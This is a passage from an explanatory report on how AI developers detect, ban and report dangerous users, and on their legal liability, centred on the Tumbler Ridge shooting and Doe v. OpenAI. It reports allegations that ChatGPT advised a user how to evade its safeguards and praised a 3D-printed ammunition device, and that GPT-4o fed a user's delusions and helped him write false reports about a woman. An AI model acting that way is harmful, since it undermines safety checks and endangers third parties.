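Users can also spread their misuse across several companies' models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported that more of the malicious groups it disrupted seemed to be using several models. One operation, probably Russian, had ChatGPT write prompts that appeared to be for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the finished videos. A video company would have received a prompt without the conversation that explained its purpose.

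Social networks may hold another part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how people linked to Rybar, a Russian network, sometimes used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments. Accounts on X and Telegram that seemed to come from different parts of the world then posted them. The text alone might have looked like marketing. X and Telegram could see who posted the comments, but not who wrote them.

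Outsiders sometimes find links that a developer might overlook. Lautman describes a July 2026 investigation in which the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, had paid for ChatGPT and Claude. The investigators did not establish whether those accounts were connected to Dark Clark.

Developers already exchange some information. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate, and one of its published reports helped OpenAI link an operation to an earlier disruption. Some signals, such as the fingerprint of an abuse image or the address of a fake login page, are easy to share because they mean the same thing to every company and reveal little about innocent people.

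Sharing a reviewer's suspicion about a person is riskier. If developers had shared the names of everyone on the final list in the example above, about 10,000 innocent people could have lost access to several services because of one company's mistake. They would also have had to appeal to each company separately, perhaps without learning where the accusation came from. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing names only after confirming serious harm, but other companies would get the warning later.

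### Privacy

People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, often because they don't want to ask another person. In the example, reviewers would open about a million innocent people's accounts to find fewer than a thousand dangerous ones. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and requires them to work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. It says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* that its experts review suspected child abuse only after a classifier has flagged it. These limits help but do not protect people the classifier flags by mistake.

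Governments can also request the conversations a company stores. They made 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of users' conversations or files in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the second half of 2025. Requests for other data, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in 62 cases, which involved 84 accounts. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but a company that keeps more conversations will have more to disclose.

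Deleting conversations sooner reduces the risk to users' privacy but makes misuse that unfolds slowly harder to recognise. A developer could keep only a classifier's score and delete the text. That would reveal less about the user, but if the user later appealed a ban, nobody could check whether the score had been right.

Some tools let a developer look for patterns without employees reading individual conversations. Anthropic introduced one, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few users, and a model describes each remaining group. Analysts normally see only these descriptions. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, a few authorised employees can trace a suspicious group back to its accounts. In this way, the company found a network of automated accounts producing spam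 for search engines, although no single conversation had broken its rules.

The privacy protection also limits what Clio can find. Spammers and propagandists tend to produce many similar conversations, which form a large group. The conversations of the man asking about the councillor and the town hall may be unlike anyone else's, so Clio would either discard them or place them in a group of harmless conversations about local government.

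## Warning the police about a dangerous user

A user who is banned for planning violence loses access to the model but can still carry out the plan. The police might be able to stop the user, or the intended victim might get out of the way, but neither may know about the conversations. When a developer reports a user to the police on its own initiative, the report is called a law-enforcement referral. In the best-known case, OpenAI decided against a referral, and eight months later the user killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge.

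### The Tumbler Ridge accounts

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small community in northern British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether the company should tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, later told the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral at the time. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had debated whether to alert the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

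Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for recognising people it had banned for violence did not detect her. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and finally herself. She wounded 27 other people, according to the B.C. Government (2026).

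OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. This suggests that something in the account could have identified her, though O'Leary does not explain why the system missed the connection.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February and said afterwards that they were "disappointed". In O'Leary's letter two days later, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and refer distressed users to local help. It also promised to check periodically how sensitive its software is to signs of violence.

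In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

### The old threshold and the new one

O'Leary's letter also describes a revised threshold. OpenAI now looks for "an imminent and credible risk" rather than planning. It made its criteria more flexible because a dangerous user may never tell ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.

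The man in the earlier example asked about a councillor, the councillor's public appearances and bag searches at the town hall. He arguably revealed a target, but he mentioned no weapon or date and did not say that he planned to hurt anyone. Under the old threshold, a reviewer would probably have closed the case without a referral. Under the revised one, the reviewer could also consider whether he had written about revenge or had recently become more agitated. Reviewers would catch more people who keep their plans to themselves, but would also rely more on personal judgment.

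O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. That is hard to reconcile with the word "imminent", since the attack came eight months later. The conversations may have made an attack seem closer than it was, or OpenAI may now use the word loosely. In either case, outsiders can learn little from the published wording about which users the company will report.

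O'Leary dated the change in criteria to "several months" before the letter, so it probably came before the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when reporters asked for the exact date. If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence. There would have been far fewer of these than the accounts its software scans every day, and reviewers had already read the relevant conversations. O'Leary's letter does not mention OpenAI rechecking the banned accounts.

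### What the plaintiffs allege

The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter severely injured, first sued OpenAI in British Columbia's Supreme Court, according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. In April, seven victims or their families, including Gebala's, sued OpenAI and Altman in California, where the company is based. They accused the company of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints. British Columbia, which had said in July that it would sue too, announced on 21 September that it had done so.

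OpenAI admits that it flagged, reviewed and banned the account and did not call the police. The table shows the main points in dispute, drawn from O'Leary, Bot Mutiny and Bond's (2026) *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

| | Plaintiffs | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' conclusion | The conversations posed a credible threat to real people, and the company should alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) | The company found no credible and imminent planning |
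| Who decided | The global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled the reviewers, and Altman approved | Lehane was not involved, and public relations played no part |
| ChatGPT's answers | Updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content | ChatGPT turned down her requests over 1,800 times and suggested on more than 500 occasions that she seek professional help |

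The plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which in law means they believe it but cannot yet prove it from direct knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the investigators report to him. Internal messages could settle this if the cases get far enough for the plaintiffs to demand them. If the plaintiffs are right, trained reviewers recognised the danger and their superiors ignored them. On OpenAI's account, the reviewers applied a threshold that was too strict. A better threshold would fix that, but it would not stop superiors from ignoring reviewers.

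The 1,800 refusals could help either side. They suggest that the safeguards on single requests often worked. But a user refused that many times deserves a closer look, and the plaintiffs could argue that the number alone should have alerted OpenAI. That argument depends largely on how many of the refusals came on the second account, which the company says it did not know about until after the shooting.

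The magazine Mother Jones, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had also advised Van Rootselaar on how to get round its safeguards and praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively. Bot Mutiny notes that this is not necessarily a denial that ChatGPT gave the answers.

### The fight over the court and the chat logs

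In September, OpenAI asked the court in California to dismiss the victims' suits so that courts in British Columbia could hear them. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports the company's argument that the shooting raised questions about the province's police, mental-health care, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records were there. Three days after that report, the province sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, explained that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the account. The province's suit weakens OpenAI's argument, because the government whose institutions the company cited prefers the American court.

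British Columbia claims that a single call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". That would have depended on how officers responded to a report about a user aged 18 or younger who had not committed a crime. They might have visited her home, looked for weapons or contacted a doctor, or they might have filed the report without acting on it. OpenAI's list of provincial institutions suggests the same uncertainty, since each might have had its own chance to intervene.

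OpenAI had refused Sharma's request for the shooter's chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The company also asked the court to keep the logs sealed, but on 3 December the federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of that request. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

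The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge allowed only narrow redactions, such as practical guidance on making weapons. She refused to redact possible sexual content, because a central issue is how ChatGPT answered someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". She ordered the plaintiffs to release two sets of filings on 8 December: their amended complaints, which quote the conversations, and their briefs against moving the cases to Canada. The complete logs stay sealed while the parties work out a narrower request.

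The ruling matters beyond this case. Without the logs, the public has only OpenAI's word that the June 2025 conversations fell short of its threshold, and outside experts cannot judge whether the company's reading was reasonable. However, Van Rootselaar's conversations show how much a court case can expose about a user who never expected strangers to read them.

### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

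OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny dates this motion to 7 December, but IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed it weeks earlier and that a less redacted version appeared that day. The argument centers on a California case about a therapist.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. Poddar did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but he seemed rational to the officers and they let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her about two months later.

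Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court decided *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* in 1976. The court began with the ordinary rule that people have no duty to control what others do or to warn those in danger. It then applied an exception for people who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, and held that therapists have such a relationship with their patients. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

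A plaintiff seeking to extend this duty to OpenAI would first have to show that the company has a comparable relationship with its users. The relationships are similar in some ways, since people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a therapist, and OpenAI can end the relationship, as it did in June 2025. Its employees had also read the flagged conversations and considered calling the police. A court could therefore impose a duty on developers whose staff have seen a serious threat, without requiring them to find every threat among hundreds of millions of users.

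OpenAI replies that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". A therapist examines a patient in person and is professionally trained to judge danger, whereas OpenAI sees text from someone it has never met, who may be lying, joking or writing fiction. Its experts may be well qualified, but they are reading someone's conversation with software rather than treating a patient.

The second obstacle is that a duty to warn may depend on an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released, without a warning, a juvenile offender who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood if released, and he killed a child. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim, finding no duty to warn because he had threatened no particular child. OpenAI could make a similar argument if Van Rootselaar never named her victims or the school. The plaintiffs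 could answer that a call to the police, unlike a warning to families, does not require knowing who the victim will be.

Confidentiality is a weaker objection to a duty to warn for AI companies than it was for therapists in 1976. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that the duty may fit AI companies more easily because software companies have less strict norms of confidentiality. This is true today, although some users would like a chatbot to keep their secrets as a therapist does. If lawmakers gave conversations with chatbots stronger protection, the argument for a duty to warn would be somewhat weaker.

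OpenAI argues that the law does not require a warning, even though its revised threshold for warning the police no longer depends on a stated target. These positions are compatible, because a company can choose to do more than it believes the law requires. But if the court agrees with OpenAI, victims could not use a duty to warn to hold the company to its policy, and OpenAI could raise its threshold again whenever it liked.

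In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, Lee (2026) considers the province's legal theory new and the obstacles to it real. OpenAI has made a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI staff had at least reviewed the account.

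### When the victim contacts the developer

In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the alleged victim herself warned OpenAI. The woman, called Jane Doe in court papers, sued in San Francisco on 9 April 2026 over the conduct of her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur. By her account, GPT-4o convinced him that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. He also used it to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients.

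The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* reproduces much of Doe's complaint. She alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a user for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated his account. She says a human reviewer restored it the next day, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was stalking. On 13 November, Doe told OpenAI who he was and what he was doing to her. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, but she says it never followed up. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

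After the suit, OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). It could apparently have suspended them five months earlier, since Doe had already identified the user by then.

If Doe's allegations are true, OpenAI knew more in this case than it did about Tumbler Ridge. It had a flag, a human review, a named victim and that victim's own description of the danger. The case is closer to *Tarasoff* in one respect, because Doe was plainly identifiable. But a warning would have done little for Doe, who already knew the man was dangerous. She needed OpenAI to close his account, preserve the evidence and perhaps warn the other people he had named.

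She accordingly accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, meaning it gave a dangerous person continued access to something he was likely to misuse. She also wants the court to order OpenAI to promptly escalate credible reports of stalking and threats, and to document its reasons whenever it reverses a safety flag. A hosting developer could follow those two orders fairly easily. Others, such as a ban on psychological analyses of identifiable people, would also prevent a user from asking why a friend seems so anxious.

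The Volokh Conspiracy doubts most of her claims, partly because she alleges emotional distress rather than physical injury, and partly because the US Constitution protects speech. The free-speech objection seems strongest against claims about what GPT-4o wrote. It seems weaker against the claim that OpenAI restored a flagged account and then neglected a report, since the company could have acted on the report without changing what ChatGPT says to anyone else.

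Reports from outsiders can also be false. An angry former partner could accuse an innocent person to get them banned or to send police to their door. But a developer that hosts the model can often compare the accusation with the account's conversations. In Doe's case, the developer could have looked for the psychological reports she described. A developer may have no way to check if it deletes conversations quickly, or if it sells its model through a cloud company that keeps the conversations itself.

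### The cost of a mistaken referral

A referral based on a misunderstanding can be much worse than a mistaken ban. Officers may arrive at the home of a novelist, or of someone who has frightening thoughts but no wish to act on them. If they expect an armed attacker, they may hurt somebody. The user may also struggle to clear the police record, and in some countries a report about a user's anger at the government could lead to prison.

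OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. If only about 9% of them were correct, as in the earlier example, about 18 would concern people planning violence and 182 would not. The actual share could be much higher, because investigators look into cases further before referring them. Even at 9%, many people would accept 182 unnecessary visits to stop 18 attacks if the visits were calm and brief, but they might not accept 182 armed raids.

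The police can also check things a developer cannot, such as whether the user has a gun licence or whether neighbours have called before. A vague threat may seem much more serious to an officer who knows that the user has just bought a rifle, so there is good reason to refer some cases before the developer is convinced of the danger. Referring cases this early works only if the police treat a referral as a reason to check rather than as proof, and if the developer sends the conversation and explains any doubts about its meaning.

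Fear of being referred to the police may discourage people from confiding in a chatbot. A teenager who imagines hurting classmates may tell a chatbot what they would never tell a parent, and it may persuade them to seek help. If they expect a police visit, they may say nothing or switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. OpenAI's account of Van Rootselaar partly supports this worry. After ChatGPT repeatedly redirected her to safer topics or support, she wrote that she disliked the newer version and would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. However, she was reacting to ChatGPT's answers, not to a threat of referral.

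A developer could reduce this deterrent by telling users clearly that it may report a credible plan to hurt others but not violent thoughts, fiction or a wish to die. A wish to die needs a different response, since a helpline may help a suicidal person more than a police officer can. The notice would make some people planning violence more careful, but it might reassure many people in distress that an angry message is unlikely to bring the police.

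### Who should set the threshold

At the time of the shooting, Canadian privacy law did not require private companies to report illegal or troubling behaviour to the police, according to Global News. OpenAI could therefore choose its own threshold for reporting users. Developers have similar discretion in other cases, such as when Anthropic decided whom to notify about the 2025 espionage campaign.

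Eby wants a national minimum threshold for every AI company and argues companies "cannot be trusted to set their own". Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also told Bond that incidents like Tumbler Ridge show the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A common threshold would at least stop a company from attracting users by promising never to call the police. The public could also debate the rule before the next shooting instead of learning about it afterwards.

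In February, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that several bills on AI safety were in preparation, including an update to the privacy law. He gave no date for that update and did not say whether it would require companies to report dangerous users.

The B.C. Government (2026) has asked for reporting thresholds that apply "when serious safety concerns or credible risks are identified". This would cover far more people than OpenAI's revised threshold, which still requires the risk to be imminent. The man asking about the councillor might well raise a serious concern, but so might thousands of people who are just curious about crime. A law that required a report only when a user had stated a target, means and time would exclude most of them, but it could also miss someone like Van Rootselaar.

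A law's penalties would affect companies' behaviour as much as its wording. If it punished a company for failing to report but not for reporting carelessly, the safest course would be to send the police every doubtful case, and officers would have to find the few urgent ones. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring a trained person to review each case and give written reasons, and by having the police tell the company how each referral turned out. The company could then publish how often it was wrong, which cannot be worked out from OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals.

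## When courts can hold a developer liable for what users do

Victims have sued AI developers for other wrongs besides failure to warn. Most US lawsuits over chatbots are tort claims, which seek compensation for an injury and don't depend on a contract. Judges in each state have made much of this law case by case, so a claim that succeeds in California might fail in Florida. The broadest tort is negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan considers it the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers today. A plaintiff claiming negligence has to prove a duty of care, a breach and causation.

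### Duty

A company generally owes a duty of care when its own conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury, but not when it fails to protect a stranger from someone else. Hosting a model can fit either case. If a gunman uses a chatbot to plan an attack, his victims can argue that the developer's own servers generated the advice, and the developer can argue that it only failed to stop a criminal.

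Liability also depends on the kind of loss. The teacher who lost her savings to fake bank emails suffered no physical injury, and negligence law protects people against purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, for instance, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This duty would help a customer cheated by the model itself more than it would help the teacher, because a man deceived her and used the model only to help write the emails.

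Judges can also rule that an ordinary business does not have a particular duty. US courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. Judges rather than juries decide whether a duty exists, so a developer that wins on this point can avoid a trial.

### What reasonable care costs

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would take in its position. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If the precaution would make the harm less likely but not prevent it entirely, the comparison is between B and the reduction in P × L.

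Suppose a check on requests would cost a developer $2 million and cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 1% to 0.4%. Expected harm would fall by $3 million, from $5 million to $2 million. That is more than the check costs, so reasonable care requires it. But if the check also blocked enough honest work to cost legitimate users $1.5 million, its full cost would be $3.5 million and the developer could leave it out.

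| | No check | Check that blocks no honest work | Check that also blocks honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $5 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost of the check | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Legitimate users' losses | $0 | $0 | $1.5 million |
| Total | $5 million | $4 million | $5.5 million |

The answer changes when users' losses pass $1 million. A developer might therefore be negligent for leaving out an accurate filter but not an inaccurate one. The standard also rises as safeguards get cheaper. For example, Anthropic has made its classifiers much cheaper to run, and a company that could easily do the same would have trouble arguing that filters are too expensive.

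In a real case, nobody would know the chance of harm was 1%. Lawyers would argue from earlier incidents, the developer's tests and its competitors' practices, and jurors might not calculate anything. The developer's records could prove the plaintiff's case, for instance if staff had proposed the check and managers had rejected it to save money.

Releasing a model with a known flaw may not be enough to make a developer liable. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation over false statements that ChatGPT made about him, and argued that the company was negligent to release a chatbot it knew to be unreliable. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), the court reasoned that this argument would amount to strict liability, or liability without fault. The court also counted in OpenAI's favour that it had warned users about errors. Defamation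 has its own rules, so the decision doesn't settle cases about deaths, but it suggests that plaintiffs will have to name something OpenAI should have done differently.

### Causation and the user's own crime

Courts usually ask whether the injury would have happened without the breach. This test is stricter than the philosophical one in the first section, under which the developer was a cause of the teacher's loss even if the man could have written equally good emails himself. In court, her claim could fail if he could have done so.

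*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case. A hosted model's logs can show what a user asked and read, but not what he would have done without the model. Someone who asked a chatbot how to load a rifle could have watched a video instead. That argument is harder to make about someone whose delusion grew over months of conversation.

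Even if the model contributed to the harm, the developer can argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause, a later act so independent or unexpected that the law holds only the criminal responsible. This argument generally fails if the developer's conduct was careless because it risked such a crime. A hotel that leaves its master keys on the reception desk can't put all the blame on a thief who uses them. Similarly, a developer that carelessly switched off its phishing filter could hardly claim that phishing was unexpected.

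Plaintiffs and developers disagree about how much a developer must foresee. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that "OpenAI knew this would happen". OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360. Both could be right, since Joshi is describing a general risk and OpenAI is describing one user. A general risk may be enough for a claim that ChatGPT needed better safeguards for everyone, but a claim that OpenAI should have banned the gunman depends much more on what it knew about him.

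Suicide raises a similar problem, because courts have traditionally treated it as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. Many make an exception if the defendant caused the mental illness that led to the suicide. This may be why the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who killed himself, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness as well as his death, as the law firm McGuireWoods reports in *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

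### Defective products

Under product liability law, the seller of a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes even if the seller took reasonable care, and bystanders can generally sue as well as buyers. The defect may be a flaw in the design or a missing warning. California lets a plaintiff prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, argue that ChatGPT failed to meet consumers' expectations.

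These rules apply to products, not services, and courts have usually treated software as a service. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida accepted in 2025 that a chatbot could be a product where the plaintiff complained about specific features of its design. On that reasoning, the rules could cover a claim about a missing age check, but probably not one about an offensive sentence, which is more like the contents of a book.

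Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product. Plaintiffs who lost on this point could still sue for negligence. In 2023, a California judge held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against their owners go ahead.

A plaintiff who challenges a design often has to describe a safer one. National Law Review objects that engineers can't identify the faulty part of a model because they can't trace its answer to a particular piece of programming. Hosting partly solves this, because the developer can run the same conversation through a different version of the model and compare the answers. When OpenAI withdrew its excessively flattering update to GPT-4o, for example, it restored an earlier version. A plaintiff harmed by the update could propose that version as the safer design, but would still have to show that it would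 probably have prevented the injury.

### Dangerous users and careless monitoring

Joshi, like Jane Doe, accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment. To prove this claim, a plaintiff must show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to use the thing dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend.

Courts developed the rule for physical objects, so they would have to extend it to a model that never leaves the developer's servers. The plaintiff must also show that the developer had reason to distrust this particular user, which an ordinary account may not provide. But hosting helps the plaintiff because the developer supplies the model again with every request, whereas someone who lends a friend a car can't easily take it back. What the developer learns about a user after granting access therefore affects whether it should keep serving that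 user.

Negligent undertaking is a claim against someone who had no duty to help but chose to, and did it carelessly. Michael Lines makes this claim against OpenAI in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Under the usual rule, someone who carelessly performs a protective service is liable to an injured third party only if the carelessness increased the danger, they had taken over another party's duty to the victim, or somebody relied on the help.

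A developer that monitors accounts for threats and overlooks an obvious one has arguably begun to protect potential victims but done it badly. However, most victims have never heard of the monitoring, so they can't have relied on it, and they may be in no more danger than if the developer had not monitored at all. A victim's claim would be stronger if the developer had told an application builder that it watched for threats and the builder had stopped watching as a result.

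Without these limits, developers could be liable for every mistake in monitoring, and they could protect themselves by monitoring less. But a developer that doesn't monitor at all could still be liable, because a court might decide that reasonable care required monitoring.

### Aiding and abetting

Someone who knowingly gives substantial help to a wrongdoer can be liable along with them. Three recent Supreme Court decisions make this hard to prove against a company that offers the same service to everyone.

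In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a victim of an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an antiterrorism law because ISIS had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies because, although they knew ISIS was among their users, they had treated it like any other user and had no special connection to the attack. The Court left open the possibility that a company could be liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something exceptionally dangerous.

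In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused US gun makers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting, which requires joining in a crime and wanting it to succeed. Knowing that some dealers break the law and doing too little about it is not enough.

*Cox v. Sony* (2026) concerned an internet provider that kept serving customers after record companies had reported them for pirating music. The Court ruled for the provider, holding that a service provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement, meaning that it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. The case is about copyright, but other courts may well follow its reasoning in cases about violence or fraud.

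A developer that knows only that some of its users commit fraud is in much the same position as these companies. But Cox carried data and Twitter carried other people's posts, while a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. If that answer is a plan for a crime, the help is much more direct. The plaintiff must still show that the developer knew about the crime and meant to assist it, and usually no employee has read the conversation.

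A plaintiff would have the strongest case if reviewers recognised a crime in progress and kept the account open. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, which makes the aiding and abetting claim in that case harder. The exception for dangerous goods might also apply to a developer that gave an obvious criminal access to a model built for hacking. None of these decisions protects a developer from an ordinary negligence claim, which requires neither knowledge of the crime nor an intention to help.

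### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, such as a user's libel on a forum. The protection does not cover a service that helped to create the information, and a hosted model composes its answers on the developer's servers. National Law Review considers a Section 230 defence highly unlikely to succeed, although a developer could argue that the user wrote the prompt and other people wrote the training data.

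Section 230 offers more protection to companies that distribute other people's material. A federal judge in California dismissed claims against Google over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in its store because Section 230 barred them, although the plaintiffs may revise their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Meta has relied on the same law to attack a verdict that it and Google harmed a young woman's mental health, arguing that third-party content, not the platform itself, addicted her, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. OpenAI could make a similar argument if ChatGPT had only quoted a web page, but not if ChatGPT had written the harmful advice.

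Even a good Section 230 defence may now take longer to end a case. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that the law provides a defence against liability, not immunity from lawsuits. *Section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Masnick and Beadon, criticises the ruling on the grounds that the law's main benefit was ending bad cases as early as possible.

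### Free speech

The First Amendment can limit private lawsuits as well as government censorship. In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots wrote. The court allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was protected speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls this a "punt" because the court left the main question for later.

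Even if courts treat a model's answers as speech, some answers may still lack protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for such instructions has a much better argument. Joshi argues that free speech can't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. As in Doe's case, that argument seems strongest for claims about monitoring and access.

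A company can also be liable for a model's false statements. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, over statements its AI had made. The ruling only lets the case continue. Walters' case got further and he lost, so these two suits don't yet show how courts will usually treat such claims.

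### Breach of the terms of use

In its November 2025 response to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms forbid minors from using the service without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from bypassing its safeguards. A user's breach of such terms may persuade a jury that the user caused the injury, or lead it to reduce the damages because both sides were at fault.

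In product liability, misuse is generally a defence only if the seller could not have foreseen it. A developer can weaken this defence by banning a use in its terms, because it evidently expects some people to try what it bans. The terms are also weak evidence that the developer took care unless it enforces them. If OpenAI forbids children to use ChatGPT alone but makes no effort to find out which users are children, a court may give the rule little weight.

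The writing assistant's terms also don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as the teacher, so a clause limiting the developer's liability to users could not reduce her claim. The man's breach of the terms might still help the developer argue that he alone was to blame. A developer can't blame the model, at least in California, where a recent statute prohibits defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

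### What the plaintiffs allege

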